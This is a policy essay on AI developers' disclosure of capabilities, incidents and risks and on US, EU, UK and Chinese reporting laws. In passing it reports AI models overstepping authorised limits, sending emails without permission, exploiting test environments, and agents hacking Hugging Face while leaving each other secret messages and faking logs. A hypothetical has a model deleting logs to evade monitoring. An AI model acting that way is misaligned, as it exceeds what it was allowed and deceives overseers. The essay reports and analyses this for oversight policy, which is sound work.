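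OpenAI's reasons for slowing down were also mixed. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi, who quotes the interview, suspects that this misalignment, more than the hacking threshold, was the main reason for OpenAI's strong reaction. He may be right, and anyone who read only the cyber rating would have missed much of what worried the company.

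The public knows even less about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. It would be useful to know how often it overstepped them, how serious the cases were and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. Developers may publish nothing about a model they shelve, although a regulator would probably learn more from its failures than from a released model's system card, which can run to hundreds of pages.

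### What outsiders can reconstruct

A reader of a system card can check whether the rating follows from the reasons given, compare scores with those of earlier models and, once the model is on sale, repeat any public tests. These checks are worth doing because a rating that contradicts the company's own evidence would be embarrassing. Some of the published evidence is also unflattering. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the February report on Opus 4.6 disclosed that in tests the model had given some help with chemical weapons and sent emails without permission.

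It is much harder to reconstruct how the company weighed this evidence. The published text usually doesn't show what earlier drafts concluded, which employees disagreed, or what result would have led to a different rating. Anthropic also removed some text from the public version of its 2025 pilot report, possibly for good security reasons, and readers can't check how much of the argument depends on the missing passages.

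A verbal rating such as "low" can hide large differences in estimated risk. Suppose a company thinks its model could cause a catastrophe by sabotage only if the model attempted it, evaded monitoring and then succeeded. If the company puts the chances of these steps at 10%, 10% and 1%, each assuming the previous steps have happened, the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If it puts them at 30%, 50% and 10%, the risk is 1.5%, which is 150 times higher. The company might call either risk "low". Publishing the three estimates would let outsiders see where they disagree, though the estimates would be little better than guesses.

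Neither the government nor the developer knows the true chance that the developer's model would attempt sabotage, but the developer knows how confident its own experts are and whether they agree with each other.

### Misuse and near misses

Developers also hold nearly all the records of attempted misuse. They know which accounts they have banned and why, what those users tried before being banned, and which requests their filters blocked.

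Publishing totals would be of limited help. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model each month, and the developer catches and bans 20% of them, or 200. If better software raises the share to 40%, the developer bans 400, although the amount of misuse hasn't changed. An official who saw only the number of bans might conclude that misuse had doubled. To interpret the figure, the official would need to know when the developer changed its detection methods and how well they work on planted examples of misuse.

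OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that a flag from its monitoring software means only that someone should review what an agent did, and that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. This makes it hard to say when a company "knows" about an incident, because an employee may have read a flag but not yet investigated it. A company could shorten the official time it took to report an incident by dating discovery from the end of the investigation instead of the first flag.

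OpenAI's monitoring produces a large amount of such material. According to AI News, an OpenAI model reads the full record of each session in which staff use a standard coding agent, including the agent's written reasoning, and rates the severity of every interaction. OpenAI also has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that users became unhappy, and then check whether the chatbot did something wrong. It only uses conversations whose users allow this.

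Near misses are the hardest incidents for outsiders to learn about, because there is no victim to complain. Anthropic disclosed in its August post that models had exploited various faults in its test environments, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and then let some staff use the model again. It published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

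Developers also lack some information about misuse. They rarely learn what a banned user did next, and can't see whether the same person opened an account with a competitor. Police or intelligence agencies may know who the person is but not what that person asked the model.

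## What developers publish by choice, and why they hold back

Developers can choose whether to publish much of what they know about their models' capabilities, safeguards, incidents and risks. One argument in economics implies that they would publish nearly all of it even if no law required it. If outsiders treat silence as a sign of bad news, every company whose news is better than outsiders assume has a reason to publish it.

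Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out versions of this argument in 1981. Economists often call it the "unraveling" argument (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018).

### How silence unravels

Suppose companies' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it can't lie. Customers pay more for safer models, and they assume a silent company has the average score of all silent companies.

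If every company stays silent, customers rate each one at 50. A company with a score of 80 would gain 30 points by publishing, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. The companies still silent now range from 0 to 50, so customers rate them at 25. Those above 25 then publish too, the rating of the rest falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. A government could then learn every score just by reading what companies publish.

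Here the best companies can prove their quality, which forces the others to disclose theirs too. Sellers in Akerlof's car market had no way to prove that a car was good, so the best cars left the market.

In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades. If the argument always held, few companies would mind a law that made them disclose, and only the dirtiest restaurants would have objected to this one.

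### Where the unraveling stops

Publishing can hurt a company, for example because competitors learn from the results. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 20 points, and let *t* be the score at which a company does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Silent companies have scores from 0 to *t*, so customers rate them at *t*/2. A company that scores exactly *t* gets *t* − 20 if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when *t* is 40, so companies that score below 40 stay silent.

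All companies that score below 40 therefore stay silent. A company that scores 30 would keep only 10 points after the cost of publishing, while silence gets it 20. Customers correctly infer that silent companies average 20, but they can't tell one that scores 5 from one that scores 35.

Ronald Dye (1985) dropped a different assumption, that every company has evidence about its own quality. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has no evidence, because it ran no test or the test was inconclusive, and that it can't prove that it has none. If the company stays silent, it isn't necessarily hiding a bad result.

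Take 200 companies. On average, 100 have no evidence and must stay silent, and their true scores average 50. The other 100 know their scores, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so *t* of them fall below any threshold *t*. These also stay silent, and their scores average *t*/2. The average for all silent companies is

(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*).

A company at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when this average equals *t*. That gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41.4. Of the roughly 141 silent companies, 41 are hiding a bad result and 100 have no result to publish. Customers rate all of them at 41, about twice the average score of the companies hiding a result. Even if only one company in ten had no evidence, companies with scores below 24 would still do better by hiding them.

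The argument also depends on readers noticing silence. Suppose every company has evidence and can publish it free of charge, but half of the customers infer nothing from silence and rate silent companies at 50. The threshold *t* below which companies stay silent is then the average of *t*/2 and 50, or about 33.

| Assumption | Companies that know their score stay silent if it is below | Average rating of a silent company |
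|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 20 points | 40 | 20 |
| Even chance of having no evidence | 41 | 41 |
| Half of the readers ignore silence | 33 | 33 |
| Cost of 20 points and even chance of no evidence | 63 | 43 |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these costs and chances for AI companies. But in every row after the first, the companies with the worst results are the ones that hide them. A government that relies on voluntary publication will therefore learn more about developers with good results than about the ones it has more reason to worry about.

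One advantage of letting companies hide bad results is that it encourages them to test. In Dye's case, a company without a test gets a rating of 41, while a company that tests averages about 59, because it publishes a good result and hides a bad one. If a law made companies publish every result, customers would know that a silent company hadn't tested and would rate it at 50. Companies that tested would also average 50, so a company that cared only about its rating would gain nothing from testing.

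### Which conditions fail for AI

Dye's assumption fits AI companies well, because outsiders usually don't know which tests a developer has run on a model, especially before release. If a developer doesn't say whether its model can help with chemical weapons, it may have found that the model can, found that it can't, or never tested for it. Tests that "cannot rule out" a danger are also common, and a developer that publishes nothing after one may have little informative to publish.

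Even published results are hard to compare. In the example, every company has a score on the same scale, so customers can see that 70 beats 60. Real developers choose their own tests and settings. On AI research, as noted earlier, Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports that it has built an "intern", so neither company looks worse for not publishing the other's measure.

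The assumption that companies can't lie may be the least realistic. An outsider needs labelled examples and access to a filter to check a claim that it catches 99% of harmful requests. If a company whose filter catches 80% could safely claim 99%, careful readers would ignore that claim from any company, and one whose filter did catch 99% would gain little by publishing. Lying is risky because staff can leak the truth, but a company can get much of the same benefit by using an easy test or selecting flattering results.

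Many customers also don't penalize developers for withholding safety information. Someone choosing a coding assistant cares whether the code works, and has little reason to pay less because the developer hasn't published its tests of whether the model could help someone build a bioweapon, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The government and the public care more about such tests, but their purchases don't determine the company's revenue.

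Different readers may want opposite things. A high score on a hacking test could impress investors but alarm a regulator, and a developer that publishes the score can't choose which of them reads it. A CLS Blue Sky Blog article concludes in its title that silence is safest for companies that are unsure what their audience prefers.

Publishing can also harm a company. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that companies hide their training data partly because of copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. They also suggest that companies treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that reporting a model's risks could make it easier for injured customers to sue. Good capability scores, by contrast, help sell the model. Companies can therefore be expected to publish more about what their models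 can do than about what could go wrong.

### The transparency index

Wan and colleagues, researchers at Stanford and other universities, measured how much companies disclose using an index of 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores, and these disputes raised the average by almost ten points.

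The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024, and 40.69 in the third and latest edition, from December 2025, which covered 13 companies. In that edition, IBM got 95, the highest score so far, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

The fall from 58 exaggerates the decline. For the 2025 edition, the researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept nine unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added companies that disclose little, including xAI and Alibaba. Most companies would probably have lost points even if they had published as much as before. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution about the comparison, although its headline says transparency plummeted.

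Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies than before described the stages of training. Only seven companies agreed to prepare reports for the researchers, down from 14, so the researchers compiled the other six themselves. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part.

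The evidence supports the prediction about risks and capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests, and none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

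A company's total can mislead someone interested mainly in dangerous capabilities, because a question about water use counts as much as one about risk tests. The results by category, in per cent, are more useful:

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 37 |
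| Monitoring after release | 57 | 71 | 43 | 29 | 0 | 100 | 43 |
| Computing power | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 100 | 26 |
| Properties of training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 15 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed as much as IBM about the safeguards in their models, but nothing that counted about computing power or the properties of their training data. Companies also scored low on data about how people use the models, averaging 25%, and on the models' impact, averaging 29%. They scored highest on subjects that customers need to know about anyway, such as acceptable use and advice for other developers.

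Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that low transparency is mostly a choice. IBM answered every question about what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral answered none. IBM's answers are good evidence that disclosure is possible, but the company may have had less to lose. It estimated the model's total cost at $10 million, and a company that spends a hundred times as much on a frontier model has secrets that competitors want more.

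Business customers may also push developers to disclose more. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and technical staff may ask more questions than someone using a chatbot at home. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very bad score but gain little from a very good one. If so, publicity gets large companies to disclose enough to avoid the bottom of the ranking, which is well short of full disclosure.

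The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, so it says nothing about the documents that came with later models.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent assessment that covers safety practices as well as openness. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence from public documents and a survey up to 3 June 2026 and published the grades in July.

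| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

Eight of the nine companies scored higher on information sharing than they did overall, and the ninth scored the same. The leading companies may be better at describing their safety work than at doing it. But the experts graded each area against its own standard, so a B in one area and a C in another aren't directly comparable.

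Some of the indicators are also odd measures of openness. A company can earn credit for information sharing by endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could publish everything it knows and still disagree with that statement. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's own survey, which five did. xAI had taken part in earlier editions but didn't respond this time.

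The index is limited by the same lack of disclosure it is meant to measure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful and that it struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its practices. It couldn't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely say. A low grade is therefore a reason to ask a company questions, but it doesn't show that the company is careless.

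### The promises of 2023

Developers sometimes promise to share information. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights, report publicly on capabilities and safety, and share information about risks with governments and each other.

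*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on them, counting only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%.

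Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also promotes them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 companies getting zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7% each, so the average for all 16 could be at most 21%.

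The 53% isn't the share of promises that companies kept, because a company got a zero whether it had broken a promise or had kept it without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company might not be free to say what it had told the government. Companies also got some of the high scores without having to do anything. The best result, for marking AI-generated sound and images, was partly due to companies that don't make such models and so had nothing to mark.

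The study does show that, for about half of the promises, the public couldn't tell whether companies had kept them. The administration hadn't set up any way to monitor the promises, and many were too vague to check. For instance, companies committed to "advancing privacy", and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count. Their two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each promise within a set period, such as six months, which would have taken the signatories little effort.

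Outside scoring can lead companies to publish more. In the later transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result partly to their own requests, which prompted some companies to disclose this for the first time. They assessed different companies and asked a somewhat different question, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, several companies evidently had security information they could publish without harm but didn't publish it until asked.

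### What companies publish anyway

Developers also publish more than the simple theory would predict, since few customers would have left over shorter documents. The leading companies release very long system cards, and Anthropic has published risk reports that include unflattering test results, along with outside reviews of those reports. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing its models' system prompts (standing instructions) and descriptions of how the models should behave, and credits OpenAI with regularly reporting misuse it has stopped.

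The incident reports of 2026 are stronger evidence for the voluntary approach. After OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed three break-ins that apparently no outsider was about to expose. One company's admission seems to have made it harder for others to stay silent, a little like the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

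But it didn't get very far, because outsiders don't know which developers have searched their records as thoroughly. As in Dye's case, a company with no published incidents may have had none, may not have looked or may be keeping quiet. Some of the disclosures were also less voluntary than they seem. OpenAI published its six reports on misbehaving models after journalists had uncovered related behaviour, and a company that had told a victim about a break-in had to expect the victim to talk.

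Companies may publish bad news for several reasons that the model leaves out. Some of their staff believe the risks are serious and want the world to know. A company that admits faults may find it easier to convince people when it says a model is safe, and one that expects a leak or a new law may prefer to disclose the news first. Critics of the companies sometimes underestimate these motives, which are real but strongest at a few developers. According to the two indices, most of the others publish much less, and Anthropic's openness does not oblige xAI to follow.

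The indices are somewhat out of date on this point. The transparency index predates all the risk reports and incidents mentioned here, and the institute finished collecting evidence before the attack on Hugging Face. A new edition of either might give Anthropic and OpenAI more credit for reporting incidents, but perhaps also lower their scores because the incidents occurred.

### How companies withdraw promises

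A developer can stop publishing something or withdraw a promise whenever it likes, unless a law or contract prevents it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that promise, one of its best known, in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

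The old promise gave outsiders information even when Anthropic published nothing else. If the company was still working on a model, outsiders who believed the promise could conclude that it considered its safeguards adequate. Under the new policy, the company might instead be continuing because a competitor is close behind.

Suppose Anthropic would judge its safeguards inadequate for 20 out of every 100 models. If it reliably kept a promise to pause in those cases, it would continue with only the other 80. If the promise lapses whenever a competitor is close, and a competitor is close half the time, it would also continue with 10 of the 20. Outsiders who see it continue would then have to allow for a one in nine chance (10 of 90) that the company itself considers the safeguards inadequate. If a competitor is always close, the chance is one in five, and outsiders learn nothing about the safeguards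 from seeing the work continue.

Outsiders also can't easily check the new condition. Whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends on unreleased models at several companies, and Anthropic itself can only estimate how good its competitors' models are.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If one company pauses and the rest carry on, the most cautious developer loses influence and the danger may not fall. A promise that a company would break under pressure is also misleading, so it is better to withdraw it openly beforehand. The same revision increased disclosure in other ways, because Anthropic now builds its policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Outsiders can learn more from a good risk report than from the absence of a pause, although Anthropic can also rewrite the policy that promises those reports.

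The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

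The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven graders, as saying that companies now plan to release new systems even if this is demonstrably unsafe. That seems too strong, because a company can drop its promise to stop in every such case without announcing that it will always go ahead, and the frameworks still call for safeguards. Outsiders do have less to hold the companies to than they had in 2025.

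Outsiders know that Anthropic changed its policy because the earlier version was public, so anyone could compare the two and object, as the graders did. A developer that had kept its rules for pausing in an internal memo could have relaxed them without anyone outside finding out. This gives companies a reason not to publish firm commitments, since they get criticised if they later weaken them. The three companies with failing grades received less attention for their silence than Anthropic did for its revision.

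## What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already require frontier developers to report on their models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The three state laws are closely related. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's legislators first passed their own text and then replaced much of it with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will deploy those models in all three states.

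### The four laws side by side

This is the position in December 2026:

| Law | Who is covered | What they report | To whom | By when | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; transparency report on each new model; critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report by release; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; summaries every three months | Framework and transparency reports public; the rest confidential | $1 million per violation |
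| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same models as in California | Much the same, plus a statement that identifies the developer | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk; summaries every three months; statement every two years | Framework and transparency reports public; summaries confidential | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats (accounts differ) |
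| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same, plus a statement and yearly audits | The public; the state emergency agency and attorney general | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk; framework and audits from 2028 | Framework, transparency reports and audit summaries public; internal-use assessments confidential | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
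| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; stricter duties from 10^25 operations | Notice of the model; technical documentation; serious incidents; under the Code, a framework and model reports | EU AI Office | Notice in two weeks; incidents "without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | Mostly confidential; summary of training data public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

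An operation is a single calculation during training, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The EU threshold is one-tenth of that, so the Act's stricter duties apply to more models.

The penalties differ more than the reporting duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. Carahsoft, a supplier of government software, lists Illinois's penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Accounts of the New York law conflict: Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cap of $1 million per violation, while AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Either amount is small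 for a frontier developer, though a company that missed many reports could be fined several times.

Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't sign must show this by other means. The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report: two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

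### Public documents and confidential reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

Developers also have to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the day customers get it. A smaller developer's report needs little more than a web address, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card.

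According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer that runs few tests can therefore comply by summarising just those, unless it has promised more in its own framework.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes voluntary disclosure somewhat more credible, since the argument that good companies will reveal themselves assumes that bad ones can't lie. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance. The state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or its attorney general's own suspicions to detect a false statement.

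Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The text of the law on Counsel Stack allows but doesn't require officials to share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, and officials must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters (2025) overstated this when it reported that the state would share the reports, possibly with redactions.

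Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made the internal-use reports public. According to a CalMatters transcript, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told a hearing that companies would instead send the reports confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. As a result, the public documents mostly concern models on sale, while the reports about internal models go to a few officials.

### What counts as an incident

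SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which it defines as one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

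A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deception is therefore the only listed item a developer might have to report when a model has done little damage.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about the parts of the definition that cover death, injury and catastrophic damage. It is less clear whether the attack met the part on deception, because METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

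SB 53 exempts an incident during an evaluation only if it involves deception that the developer designed the test to elicit. Mission Local overstates this exemption when it writes that the reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so whether it had to report the attack seems to depend on whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives no guidance on how to judge that. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings. Those findings gave his office good reason to look at the question again, but in September its spokesperson still said only that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

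IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's law uses the same definition. The law's shorter deadline won't help if the incident isn't reportable.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, although the Assembly's analysis described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. Illinois gives developers 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois wording is better because a company can't easily delay its report by prolonging the investigation.

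OpenAI had documented the Australian Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed the government on 10 September. If such a breach were reportable, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August, and California's limit would have required one by 27 August. Neither limit would have made OpenAI discover the breach sooner. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

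### American federal rules

The US government also had a reporting requirement for a time, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

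Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law since. But in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must notify the government of security incidents involving their models and remedy them. Aydogan reports that the Force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The Force specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

A White House task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one, because an order to private companies needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution. The 2023 order had one in the Defense Production Act, but press accounts of the October statement mention no such basis. The Force also didn't have a reporting system ready. Stan writes that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, would build it. A company therefore probably wouldn't have broken federal law just by failing to report an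 incident.

A company that stays silent could still face consequences. In June the administration used export controls to get two Anthropic models switched off within hours, and one of the Force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Lying would be riskier than silence, because it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. The instruction will probably get companies to report what they consider serious, but it leaves that judgment to them.

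California's SB 53 can make a federal instruction binding. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident rules if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal requirements violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. The October statement is too vague to qualify, but a detailed reporting scheme from the Force might.

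Trump also signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the administration can challenge one in court.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute that makes frontier developers report on capabilities, internal use or incidents. UK AISI sees what companies agree to show it. British data protection law may apply if a model reads personal data, but the duty to report a breach falls mainly on the organisation responsible for the data. That organisation usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of the breach, so the deadline doesn't start while only the AI developer knows.

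### China

Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the service to the public. The authorities are particularly interested in whether the model produces content that the state forbids. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they require no filing for a purely internal model.

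### One break-in under every regime

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue uses an unreleased model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to maintain its own servers. The developer has offices in every jurisdiction discussed here, and engineers in each office use the model.

On 1 March 2027 the model finds a password online, enters a delivery company's network and reads customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is small. An engineer at the developer reads an alert on 3 March and realises what has probably happened. The security team confirms it on 10 March.

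The answer under the state laws depends on what the model did to its own records:

| Regime | If the model left its logs alone | If it deleted them to evade monitoring | Who hears, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No incident report | Report if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, by 18 or 25 March |
| New York | No incident report | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by 6 or 13 March |
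| Illinois | Probably no incident report | Probably as in California | Emergency agency and attorney general, by 6 March |
| EU | Probably a report | Probably a report | AI Office, by 8 March if the developer signed the Code |
| US federal government | Told to notify, with doubtful legal force | The same | The Super Intelligence Force, with no published deadline |
| UK | No report | No report | Nobody |
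| China | No report under the generative AI rules | No report under the generative AI rules | Nobody |

Where the table gives two dates, the earlier one counts from the engineer's reading of the alert and the later one from the security team's confirmation. A cautious lawyer would use the earlier one.

An incident report in California has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists almost the same contents for Illinois. Reports under the EU Code cover more, including the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the developer's response.

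SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the delivery company, which most needs to know. New York's and Illinois's incident reports also go to public authorities. The delivery company can't fix the security flaw or warn anyone until it finds out, at which point data-breach laws may require it to inform its customers.

California might also learn of the break-in from the developer's next summary of risk from internal use. But SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, and the developer might not consider a single minor break-in relevant to catastrophic risk.

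The EU is the only jurisdiction where the developer would probably have to report the break-in even if the model hid nothing, and that depends on whether the Act covers unreleased models.

### Does the law reach internal models?

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a proposed federal law treated internal deployment. They found three gaps: it was often unclear which internal uses the rules covered, the rules relied on assessments at fixed points although internal models change continuously, and regulators lacked the information to apply the rules.

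Their criticism of the state laws' scope seems partly too strong. They object that the laws refer to using a model "extensively internally" without defining "extensively", which leaves unclear when development becomes regulated use. But in SB 53 that word appears only in a passage on what a safety framework must describe. The duty to send summaries covers risk "resulting from internal use", however limited that use is, and the duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model has been released.

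The larger gap is in the transparency report requirement. A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available to a third party for use, but not when it lends the model to someone mainly for evaluation. A company could use a model internally for two years and let outside testers examine it without ever having to publish a report on it.

New York could clarify the terms of its law without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules. But Kwon and Casper note that the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the developer in the example had no staff using the model there, it might have no obligations under the law.

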